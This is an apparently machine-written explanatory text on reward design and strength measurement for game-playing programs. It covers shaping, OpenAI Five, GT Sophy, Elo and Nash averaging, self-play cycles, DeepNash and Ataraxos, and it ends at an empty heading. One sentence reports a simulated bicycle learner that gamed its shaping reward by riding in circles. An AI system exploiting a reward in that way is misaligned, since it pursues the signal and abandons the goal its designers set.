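The reward for a draw determines how much risk a player should take to avoid one. It is usually 0, halfway between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Suppose one move secures a draw and another wins with probability p and otherwise loses. If a draw is worth d, the risky move is better when 2p − 1 > d, or p > (1 + d)/2. At d = 0, it must win more than half the time. A tournament that awards three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss in effect sets d to −1/3, which lowers the threshold to one in three. A player who must win the last game of a match should treat a draw as a loss, and then any chance of winning justifies the risk.

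In an AlphaZero-style program, the designer can't simply give both players the same negative reward for a draw. The search treats whatever is good for one player as equally bad for the other, so the game must be zero-sum, meaning that the two rewards add up to zero. If a draw is worth −0.2 to White, it must be worth +0.2 to Black.

Braun's chess network predicts separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and its search scores a position as the probability of a win minus that of a loss. A certain draw and a position that each side is equally likely to win both score 0, even though the network distinguishes them. Because the network predicts draws separately, a designer could change the value of a draw in the search without changing the network's predictions.

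### Discounting slow wins

A program rewarded only for winning has no incentive to finish a won game quickly. Braun encountered this problem when many of his training games approached a limit of 250 plies (a ply is one move by one player). He responded with *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a number slightly below 1 for each ply before the program receives it.

Braun's search multiplies the values it passes back by 0.99 per ply. A win ten plies away is worth 0.90, and a win sixty plies away 0.55. Losses shrink in the same way, so the losing side has a reason to hold out. This has much the same effect as Zermelo's convention for breaking ties, but discounting also affects which risks the search takes. Suppose the search finds a certain win in sixty plies and a gamble that ends in ten, with an 85 percent chance of winning and a 15 percent chance of losing. The gamble is worth (0.85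 − 0.15) × 0.90 = 0.63, so the search would choose it over the certain win, which is worth 0.55.

Braun applied a milder discount of 0.998 per remaining ply to the results he trained the network on. For a position 100 plies before a win, the training target puts about 82 percent of its weight on the actual result and splits the rest equally between the three possible results, which gives about 88 percent for a win and 6 percent each for a draw and a loss. This also makes the network less certain about early positions.

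Braun leaves open whether discounting helped. The program began finishing won games again after he made several changes at about the same time, including restoring endgame positions that had been missing from its training data. He did not measure the effect of either discount separately.

### Rewards that need only an ordering

Both the score utility and discounting require a designer to decide how much a larger or faster win is worth. Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid that decision with a method that requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, such as one that places quick losses below slow ones and slow wins below fast ones.

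The program keeps the outcomes of its recent training games. When a game ends, the code calculates the fraction f of those games that had a worse outcome for the player's side, and sets the player's reward to 2f − 1. A win in twenty moves may earn a high reward early in training, when most games last longer, and a low one later, when most wins take twelve. Because the reward for each outcome keeps changing, the network doesn't predict the reward directly but predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and the number of moves remaining if the game ends in a win or a loss. The search converts these predictions into a value using the latest ranking of outcomes.

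An ordering of outcomes alone cannot determine how much risk to accept, so the method in effect values each outcome by its rarity. This can have odd consequences in a game with scores. In Go, for example, a half-point loss and a half-point win are next to each other in the ranking, so their rewards are almost equal.

Schmidt and colleagues offer a variant that widens the gap. They compare two games as if the games formed a match between two players. A player who wins both games gets the full point, but if each player wins one, the player with the better overall outcome gets only a fraction α of the point. The table applies their formulas to the 100 games.

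| Outcome | Reward from ranking alone | Reward with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss by half a point | −0.21 | −0.40 |
| Win by half a point | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Win by twenty points | 0.41 | 0.40 |

A player may have to choose between a certain win by half a point and a gamble that wins by twenty points 60 percent of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. Under ranking alone, the gamble is worth 0.16 and the certain win −0.19. With α at 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.08 and the certain win 0.10, so the certain win becomes the better choice. The designer has to choose α, and so still makes part of the decision that the ordering was meant to avoid.

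Schmidt and colleagues tested the method on the "opposition game", an exercise based on chess endgames. Each player has only a king, which starts on the player's own back row and moves one square at a time. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the opposite back row. They used a board 3 squares wide and 9 long, and counted a game without a winner after 180 plies as a draw. The game is small enough that perfect play is known, so they could test each program in 18 games against a perfect opponent after every 25 training games.

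They compared four rewards: the plain result, a hand-tuned scale that fell steadily from 1 for an immediate win to 0 at the time limit, the ranking, and the ranking with α at 0.5. Programs trained on the plain result took time to stop making moves that kept a theoretical win but let the game run out of time. Even at the end of training, they did not resist as long as possible in lost positions. Programs trained on the hand-tuned reward quickly reached perfect play. Those trained on the ranking needed extra time at first because there were no past games to compare, but then they also learned quickly. With α at 0.5, programs improved faster at the start but stalled for a while, making moves that kept the win but only delayed the end of the game.

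The hand-tuned programs had an advantage in this comparison because Schmidt and colleagues scored the tests on the same hand-tuned scale. The ranking produced good results without using that scale, which is what the method was meant to show. But perfect play in this game involves no risk, so any reward that preserves the ordering has the same best moves. The comparison therefore didn't address the harder question of how much safety to give up for a larger win, and Schmidt and colleagues left Go and other complex games for later work.

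### Potential-based shaping

The rewards described so far arrive only when the game ends. Reward shaping adds rewards during play, for example when a chess player wins a pawn. These extra rewards can speed up learning, but they may also change which policy is best. If each capture in chess earned 0.1 on top of the result, a draw with fifteen captures would be worth 1.5 and a win with three captures only 1.3.

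Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a form of shaping that avoids this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), which can be any number that depends only on the position s. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount per move, or 1 if there is no discounting. In chess, the potential might be a tenth of a player's material lead, counted in pawns. Winning a pawn earns 0.1, and losing it again costs 0.1.

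The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel. With γ = 1, a game that goes through positions s₀, s₁ and s₂ earns

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle position cancels out, as do the potentials of all the intermediate positions in a longer game. The same is true with discounting, once each reward is properly discounted. If the designer sets the potential of every finished game to zero, the total extra reward is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting position, so it adds the same amount to the expected reward of every policy and can't change how the policies rank. A pawn lead still brings an early reward, but a penalty at the end of the game cancels it.

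Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of shaping based on positions and moves has this guarantee in every environment. They recall an earlier program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received rewards for progress towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A potential based on the distance to the goal would have cancelled the gains on each lap.

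The ideal potential Φ would be the perfect-play value V. With no discounting, the shaping reward for a move would then be V(s′) − V(s), which is the grade an oracle would give it. Without an oracle, the designer must guess Φ. A poor guess can slow learning or mislead a program with limited training, but it does not change which policy is best.

The 1999 theorem covers one learner in an environment that responds by fixed rules, but in self-play the opponent learns too. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several learners in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). Each player can have a separate potential, and shaping still adds a constant to that player's total reward whatever anyone does. Shaping therefore doesn't change any player's best responses or the game's equilibria, which are the sets of policies from which no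 player gains by changing policy alone. However, a game can have several equilibria, and shaping may affect which of them the players learn.

### OpenAI Five's reward table

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls a character called a hero, which becomes stronger by collecting gold and experience. A typical game lasts 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions for each hero (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

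The final result is a weak signal over so many decisions, especially with discounting. OpenAI said in its 2018 announcement of the system that it raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997 per decision during training. Even at 0.9997, a reward of 5 at the end of a 20,000-decision game is worth only about 0.012 at the start.

Berner and colleagues therefore rewarded many events during the game. Team members chose these rewards at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with Dota 2, and made only minor changes afterwards. The table lists some of them.

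| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Death of one's own hero | −1 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

Killing an enemy has a negative reward because the kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the deduction keeps the combined reward from becoming too large. The designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes collect resources much faster late in the game. So although the table lists a higher reward for destroying a barracks than for winning, after 30 minutes a barracks was worth about 1.3 and a win was still worth 5.

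To make the rewards zero-sum, the designers subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own. Otherwise, both teams could have earned large rewards by collecting gold undisturbed, whereas after the subtraction, teams that collected equal amounts gained nothing from it. A setting called "team spirit" controlled how much of each hero's reward the five teammates shared. The designers increased it during training so that heroes first learned from the effects of their own actions and later worked for the team.

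This reward is not potential-based. A hero that gains gold and then loses it keeps the reward, so the extra rewards need not cancel by the end of the game. As Berner and colleagues acknowledge, the theoretical guarantees for shaping do not apply. The policy that maximizes this reward might sometimes collect resources when it should finish the game.

The reward was good enough for OpenAI Five to beat Team OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. The program then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 public games. Of those wins, 3,140 came from games that the human players abandoned, but the program also won 99 percent of the remaining games. The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items.

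These results show that a hand-set reward can produce winning play, but not whether rewarding more than the win was necessary. Berner and colleagues call the extra rewards important for successful training. The most direct comparison, from OpenAI's 2018 announcement, used a simpler version of the game with one hero on each side. A program rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly than the usual program and stalled partway through training. It reached 70 on TrueSkill (a rating system similar to Elo), which OpenAI described as semi-professional level. The best program with shaping reached 90. The win-only run had limited computing power, so the gap may partly reflect when training stopped.

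### Fair driving in Gran Turismo

The designers of OpenAI Five could check their reward against an exact goal, because the rules of Dota 2 determine who wins. Racing drivers must also race fairly, and no formula defines fairness. They may fight hard for a corner but must not push another car off the track. When two cars touch, human stewards decide who was at fault, and reasonable people can disagree.

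Peter Wurman and colleagues faced this problem with GT Sophy, a program that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Their paper, *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes a reward with several parts. The program earned points for progress along the track and lost points for leaving it, hitting walls or letting the tyres slide. It also earned points for closing on and passing opponents, and lost them when opponents did the same to it. The passing reward works much like a potential, because a driver who passes a car and then falls behind it again gains little overall.

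The designers added further penalties to make GT Sophy race fairly. They tried several ways of turning racing etiquette into rules that a computer could apply at the moment of contact. For the public races, they chose a cautious rule that penalized GT Sophy for any collision, whoever was at fault, and they added extra penalties for contact that stewards would probably consider unacceptable, such as hitting a car from behind.

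This rule is stricter than the human standard. If another driver swerves into GT Sophy while it holds a fair line, a steward would blame the other driver, but GT Sophy still loses reward. It therefore has a reason to leave more room than etiquette requires. If the penalty is too small, the program can gain more reward by forcing its way past than it loses in the collision. If the penalty is too large, the safest choice is never to try to pass.

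A team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won the rematch by 104 to 52 that October. Wurman and colleagues changed the reward, the network and the training opponents between the two events, so the improvement can't be credited to the reward alone.

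## Win rate and ratings as measures of strength

Wurman's team judged GT Sophy by its results against particular drivers, and a stronger or weaker group would have produced different scores. Any *win rate* depends on the opponents in this way. A win rate is the share of games that a player wins against a stated opponent or group, with a draw usually counted as half a win. A player who scores 99 percent against beginners and 10 percent against champions has a win rate of about 90 percent if nine in ten opponents are beginners and the rest are champions, but 54.5 percent if half are beginners.

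Win rates can also grade individual moves, since rollouts estimate how often a player wins after making a given move. The grade depends on who plays the rest of the game, so a trap scores well against beginners but badly against champions.

### Finding opponents to measure against

A program that plays an exact copy of itself, taking each side equally often, scores 50 percent on average however well it plays. Training still works, because each game has a winner whose moves the program can reinforce. But the average can't show whether the program is getting better, so developers need to test it against other opponents.

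Past versions of an agent are the easiest opponents to obtain. AlphaGo Zero used them to test new networks, accepting a new network only if it won more than 55 percent of its games against the current best one. But a new version can pass such a test by exploiting a single weakness in its predecessor, without being any better against other opponents.

Fixed opponents allow comparisons across a whole training run, but only while those opponents can still win some games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Ataraxos won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each of five older programs. These scores have almost no room to rise, and Sokota and colleagues consider the benchmark useful only as a sanity check.

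Online ladders rank players by their results and supply human opponents. The program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* topped such a ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, win rates of 74 and 64 percent.

AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. It played under an anonymous account, so its opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that results under these conditions do not directly measure how well people could exploit the program if they played it repeatedly.

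### The Elo formula

If A and B have Elo ratings R_A and R_B, the formula predicts that A's average score against B will be

E = 1 / (1 + 10^{(R_B − R_A)/400})

For ratings of 1,700 and 1,500, the exponent is −0.5, so E = 1/(1 + 0.316) = 0.76. Only the difference matters, so ratings of 2,700 and 2,500 give the same prediction.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant, often 16 or 32. With K at 32, the higher-rated player in this example gains 7.7 points for a win and loses 24.3 for a defeat. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that ratings fitted to a full set of results stop changing when each player's total score equals the total the formula predicts, even if the scores for individual pairings differ from the predictions.

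The formula also assumes that strength is *transitive*. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. A lead of 200 points corresponds to odds of about 3.16 to 1. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, the odds multiply to 10 to 1, and A should score 91 percent against C.

### Three players in a cycle

Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent of the time, and C beats A 70 percent of the time. Each player averages one point from two games, one against each opponent, so all three receive the same rating. The rating formula then wrongly predicts a 50 percent win rate in every pairing.

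Adding an exact copy of C changes the ratings of A and B, even though neither plays differently. The ratings in the table are calculated with every pair playing equally often and the average rating set to zero.

| Player | Score from two games, without the copy | Rating | Score from three games, with the copy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.3 | −35 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.7 | +35 |
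| C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

B's rating rises because it now has two opponents it usually beats, and A's falls because it now has two it usually loses to. The formula predicts that B will beat A 60 percent of the time, but A wins 70 percent of their games. With more and more copies of C, the gap between A and B would approach 294 points. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this can distort training when a system uses Elo ratings to decide which programs to develop further.

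Balduzzi and colleagues also analysed a cycle among real Go programs that Tuyls and other researchers had reported earlier. The cycle consisted of a version of AlphaGo that used its value network, another that used its policy network, and Zen, an independent Go program. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to these three programs and five other versions of AlphaGo.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended Elo prediction |
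|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended version of Elo gives each player i two more numbers, x_i and y_i, and adds x_i y_j − y_i x_j to the rating difference when i plays j. This term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at once, which a single rating per player cannot do. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that the extended ratings can still be manipulated by adding copies of a player.

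### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to deal with copies. The method first converts each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A 70 percent win rate becomes 0.85, 50 percent becomes 0, and 30 percent becomes −0.85.

It then finds a mixture of players that no other mixture beats on average. Such a mixture is an equilibrium of a second game in which each side chooses a player to enter in a match. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. A player's Nash average is its average log-odds of winning against this mixture.

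In the cycle above, the mixture gives A, B and C a third each, and every player's Nash average is zero. With the copy included, A and B still get a third each, while C and its copy get a sixth each. A's average is still zero, because (1/3 × 0.85) − (2 × 1/6 × 0.85) = 0. An added player that loses to all the others gets no weight, so it cannot inflate any player's score.

However, Nash averages can jump after a tiny change in the results. Suppose A beats B 82 percent of the time, B beats C equally often, and C beats A 50.1 percent of the time. The mixture is then almost half A and half C, and all three players have a Nash average of zero. If A instead beats C 50.1 percent of the time, all the weight moves to A, and B's average falls to −1.5 even though B's own results haven't changed.

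Nash averaging also depends on which players are in the data. If none of them can exploit a weakness, it doesn't lower a player's rating. Because Nash averaging scores players against the hardest mixture of opponents, it may be a poor guide for choosing training opponents, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. Users may also have good reasons to weight opponents differently. If half the players on a ladder use the same style, doing well against that style is valuable there, but Nash averaging treats them all as one player.

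### How self-play can go round in circles

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) states that self-play produces stronger and stronger players if a game is approximately transitive. In a game with cycles, it is unclear which opponents a program should become stronger against.

Suppose a program always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response to it is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each new version beats the last one every time and would pass a test that requires a 55 percent win rate against the previous version, but the fourth version is identical to the first.

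Developers can miss a cycle in the ratings if they compare each version only with the one before. If each version in a cycle of three beats its predecessor 70 percent of the time, each appears to be 147 Elo points stronger than the last. After three steps, the program appears to have gained about 440 points, even though it has returned to the first version.

### Why many games resemble a spinning top

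Self-play nevertheless produced very strong programs for chess and Go. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They picture all the strategies for a game as a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the number of strategies that form cycles at that strength. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play superbly or to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle, where many strategies beat some rivals and lose to others.

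Czarnecki and colleagues proved that long cycles exist in such games by constructing players that use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following. Both players then consult a table that assigns a winner to each pair of strategies, and the other player loses on purpose. If each player can send n bits of information before the outcome is settled, there are 2ⁿ such strategies, and the table can set any pattern of wins and losses among them. In Go, the players can place stones on separate halves of the board to send about 1,000 bits each, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

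Nobody trying to win would play like this. The proof therefore shows how wide the middle of the spinning top can be, but not that its tip is narrow. Czarnecki and colleagues relied on experiments for evidence of a narrow tip. They tested nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board. For most of these games, they created about 1,000 players from tree-search programs with different search budgets and random seeds, including some programs that tried to lose.

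One study grouped players by finding their equilibrium mixture, setting aside everyone in it, and repeating the procedure with the rest. The groups were largest at middling strength and smaller towards both ends. The exception was Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing resources between battlefields, where the groups kept growing as play improved.

A further experiment tested how many opponents a learner needs. It began with a small population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with a player that beat the population on average. To make the test hard, it always chose the weakest player that qualified. Training with small populations cycled, but once the population passed a certain size, training reached the strongest player in almost all of the experiments on real games.

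The reason is easiest to see in a game with separate layers, where everyone in a higher layer beats everyone below. Suppose the population contains every player in one layer, and a newcomer beats them all. The newcomer can't belong to that layer, because the population would then include it and it can't beat itself. It can't come from a lower layer either, so it must be stronger. Programs that start out strong, near the tip, need fewer opponents because the layers there are smaller. This may be why AlphaGo Zero, which used tree search, could improve against a single opponent.

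The experiments support the spinning-top account but cover a very small sample of possible players, since even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies. Tree-search programs may miss the strange strategies that reinforcement learning discovers. Researchers later built attackers that beat top Go programs but played poorly against other opponents.

### Training against a population

*Fictitious play* avoids cycles by training each new policy against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first policy is rock and ties are broken by switching throws, the sequence begins rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper, paper, paper. The individual policies keep changing, but these twelve contain four rocks, five papers and three scissors, which is close to a third of each. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to an equilibrium,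 although the latest policy on its own may be no better than the first.

This mixture is much harder to exploit than any of its members. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an opponent who knows that a player always throws rock can win 1 per round. Against the mixture of twelve policies, the best opponent gains only 1/12 per round. This gain is the policy's *exploitability*, which in general is the value of the game for a player minus the worst average result any opponent can force on that player's policy.

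*Policy-space response oracles* let the designer choose the mixture. (An oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response, not a table of perfect-play values.) As *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the method, it starts with one random policy and repeats four steps:

1. Play the existing policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
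2. Use the table to give each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the collection.

If all the probability goes to the latest policy, the method only trains against the last version and can cycle in the same way. Equal probabilities give fictitious play. The designer can also set the probabilities to the equilibrium of the table. In rock-paper-scissors, a method that does this and starts from rock adds paper, then scissors, and then mixes the three equally, after which no new policy can gain anything. The method needs a lot of computation because it trains a full policy at every step and fills in a table that grows with each addition.

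AlphaStar's *league* was a large-scale version of this idea. Vinyals and colleagues started every agent from a network trained on human games and used three kinds of agent:

- Main agents played themselves and past members of the league, and met an opponent more often if they kept losing to it.
- Main exploiters played only the current main agents and looked for weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters played past members and looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

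The exploiters could be useful without playing well in general. When a main exploiter won with a single surprise attack, the main agents had to learn to defend against it. Vinyals and colleagues periodically reset the exploiters so that they would look for new weaknesses. The league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. It trained for 44 days and stored almost 900 players.

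In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues measured how forgetful a program was by its lowest win rate against any of its past versions. A program trained by simple self-play had a high Elo rating but was more forgetful than programs trained partly against past opponents. An average rating can rise even while a program loses the ability to beat one old strategy.

During the full run, the main exploiters became less successful, which suggests that the main agents were getting harder to exploit. This is weaker evidence than a measurement of exploitability, because the exploiters may have failed to find weaknesses that still existed.

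### Hidden information and the need to randomise

A chess player who knew the value of every position could always choose the best move, but in a game with hidden information, any predictable choice can reveal what a player knows.

Suppose Ann and Ben each put one chip in a pot, and Ann draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose. Ben can't see it. Ann may show the card, which settles who takes the pot, or bet another chip. If she bets, Ben must either fold and give up the pot, or add a chip and see the card. Ann always bets with a winning card, but she has to decide how often to bluff with a losing one.

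| How often Ann bluffs with a losing card | Ben's best response | Ann's average gain in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | 0 |
| One time in three | Folding and calling are equally good | 1/3 |
| Always | Always call | 0 |

Ann's equilibrium policy is to bluff one time in three, which guarantees her a third of a chip per round on average. In equilibrium, Ben calls two bets in three, so a bluff loses one chip on average, the same as showing the losing card. Neither move is then better than the other, but if Ann always makes the same one, Ben can take away her whole advantage. Both fixed policies in the table therefore have an exploitability of 1/3.

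Bluffing also affects how much Ann earns with a winning card. If she never bluffs, Ben folds whenever she bets, and the card earns one chip. If he calls two times in three, it earns 1.67 on average. The value of betting with a good card therefore depends on what she would have done with a bad one. Sokota and colleagues make the general point that, in games with hidden information, the value of a decision depends partly on what the players did earlier and what they would have done with different information, because this determines what each can infer about the other.

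This makes self-play unstable. When Ben calls often, training makes Ann bluff less. Ben then learns to fold more, which makes bluffing profitable again. The two policies can circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

An equilibrium policy is safe but does not necessarily win by the largest margin. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who randomises equally gives up easy wins against someone who always throws rock. A policy may therefore win less often against weak opponents because it plays safely against strong ones.

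### DeepNash

These difficulties are much greater in Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players learn an opposing piece's identity only when it fights one of their own. Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible piece configurations above 10³³, while a Texas hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program meant to approach an equilibrium in Stratego. The researchers could not train it to reduce its exploitability directly, because that would have required repeatedly finding the best possible opponent during training, which is not feasible in Stratego.

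They changed the reward instead. When a player makes move a and the opponent makes move b, the player's result r becomes

r − η ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η ln(σ(b)/σ_ref(b))

Here π and σ are the two players' policies, and π_ref and σ_ref are fixed reference policies. A player loses reward for making a move more often than its reference policy does, and gains reward when the opponent does the same. The constant η sets the strength of the penalty. This damps the circular motion, so learning settles at a fixed point. The policies at that point become the new reference policies, and the process starts again.

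Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. They start with a reference policy that chooses heads 99.9 percent of the time. With η at 0.2, one player chooses heads 89.6 percent of the time at the first fixed point and the other 26.3 percent. Further rounds bring both towards the equilibrium of 50 percent.

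In small games like this one, the process provably converges to an equilibrium. DeepNash uses a neural network to approximate the process, and nobody can calculate how exploitable the resulting policy is. The evidence for its strength therefore comes from matches. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and came third among the site's ranked players.

Sokota and colleagues argue that this result is weaker evidence of strength than it seems. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the site's final ranking for 2022 listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota's team built a rival program, but DeepNash's later record supports their caution. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, it won 19 demonstration games and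 lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

### Ataraxos

Ataraxos also learned entirely from self-play and used a penalty to prevent cycles. The penalty pulls the move-choosing network's policy towards picking a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. Sokota and colleagues combined a strong penalty with large policy changes early in training, then reduced both. The program remained underdeveloped if they reduced the penalty too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved at first but soon became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

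They also used a different draw rule for training. The website where they later tested Ataraxos declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle, but training with a limit of 100 worked better. They suggest that the shorter limit discouraged the program from wasting time.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before it moves. A separate network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces might be, and the program plays out each candidate move from many plausible arrangements. It then adjusts its policy's probabilities and samples a move from them.

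Search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218 when it was penalised for straying too far from the original policy. Without the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733 because the search chose moves that succeeded against Ataraxos's own habits but not against other players. Sokota and colleagues also caution that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego, because randomisation can make the margin between two players smaller than their results against a third would predict.

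The main test of Ataraxos was a match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, for a score of 85 percent. The match took place in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, and *Nature* published the study in its issue of 1 October 2026.

Sokota and colleagues designed the match to give Niemeijer a fair chance of finding weaknesses. They spread the games over three weeks and told him the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. If Ataraxos and Niemeijer had been equally strong and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been about 1 in 3,900. The games were not independent, however, since Niemeijer could change his approach as he learned.

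The match is better evidence than DeepNash's ladder results because a top player knew what he was facing and had time to prepare, though it tested Ataraxos against only one person. At the 2025 World Championship the following month, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Neither result puts an upper limit on how exploitable Ataraxos is, since a specially trained opponent might find a weakness that humans missed.

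Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Ataraxos trained on about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepMind said that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

The same team built a program for Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces on each side. Without search, it first beat Niemeijer, who was ranked number one in the world at the time, by 26 games to 21 with three draws. In a second series, with search, it won 31 games, lost 14 and drew five, a score of 67 percent. This is well below the 85 percent in the full game, but individual results in Barrage depend more on chance, and Niemeijer had already played 50 games against a similar version of the program.

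## Mistakes that a high win rate hides

A mistake lowers a program's win rate only if an opponent punishes it. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program and tends to miss the same things. Human opponents may never reach the positions in which the program goes wrong. Researchers can find such mistakes in a solved game by comparing the program's moves with an oracle's. If the game is unsolved, they can train another program solely to beat the first one.

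### Connect Four against a perfect solver

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a vertical grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four of their own discs wins. With perfect play, the first player wins by starting in the centre column. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used the AlphaZero method to train a program on this game and checked its moves with a solver that computes the exact value of any position.

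In 60 full games against itself, the program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5 percent of the time. In 56 positions reached by random legal moves, it did so only 58.9 percent of the time, though the small sample leaves a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Every one of the 60 games had at least one mistake, and the first came, on average, by about the second move.

The solver gives higher scores to faster wins and slower losses, much like Zermelo's convention, so some of these mistakes did not change the result under perfect play. One game that Kong and colleagues print in full includes both mistakes that changed that result and mistakes that did not. Five moves changed it. The first player opened in the sixth column, which turned a won position into a lost one. The second player later reduced the win to a draw, the first player returned to a lost position, the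 second player again reduced the win to a draw, and finally the second player turned the draw into a loss. Three other moves only lost faster or won more slowly than necessary. The remaining 31 of the game's 39 moves matched the solver, including the last 17.

The first player won this game, as the first player should with perfect play, so the result doesn't show that anything went wrong. The game would also have been a poor training example, because AlphaZero labels every position in a game with the final result, and 12 of the first 14 positions would have been labeled with the wrong winner. Across all 60 games, the player to move went on to win from 14.4 percent of the positions that the solver rated as lost for that player.

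### Chomp

Kong and colleagues ran the same test on Chomp, which starts with a rectangular grid of squares. A player chooses a square and removes it and every remaining square below it, to its right, or both. The square in the upper-left corner is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. Like Nim, Chomp is an *impartial* game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position.

On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves one row and one column of equal length, and the player can then copy each of the opponent's moves in the other line, as with two equal heaps in Nim. The program followed this strategy without mistakes in the games that Kong and colleagues print for 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards.

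On a 9-by-10 board, the same opening leaves arms of different lengths, so the opponent can make them equal and do the copying instead. Only two of the 90 opening moves win on this board, and only one of 110 wins on a 10-by-11 board. The program opened with a losing move in all 60 test games on each board. When a winning move was available, it found one 60.9 percent of the time on the smaller board and 47.4 percent on the larger. In positions sampled from random play, it found a winning move in 17 of 34 cases on the smaller board and 14 of 35 on the larger. These figures measure only whether a move kept the win, not how quickly it won.

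In the printed 10-by-11 game, the first three moves were all mistakes and none of the later ones were. In training, value estimates become reliable first for positions near the end of the game and then for earlier ones, and the training here was short. Kong and colleagues used only 7,000 games of Chomp and 14,000 of Connect Four, compared with millions of Go games for AlphaGo Zero. The tests therefore show which mistakes remain after a short training run, and a longer one might remove many of them. They also evaluated the programs with oracles rather than in matches against people or other programs, so their description of the play as strong is hard to check.

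### Training on the oracle's answers

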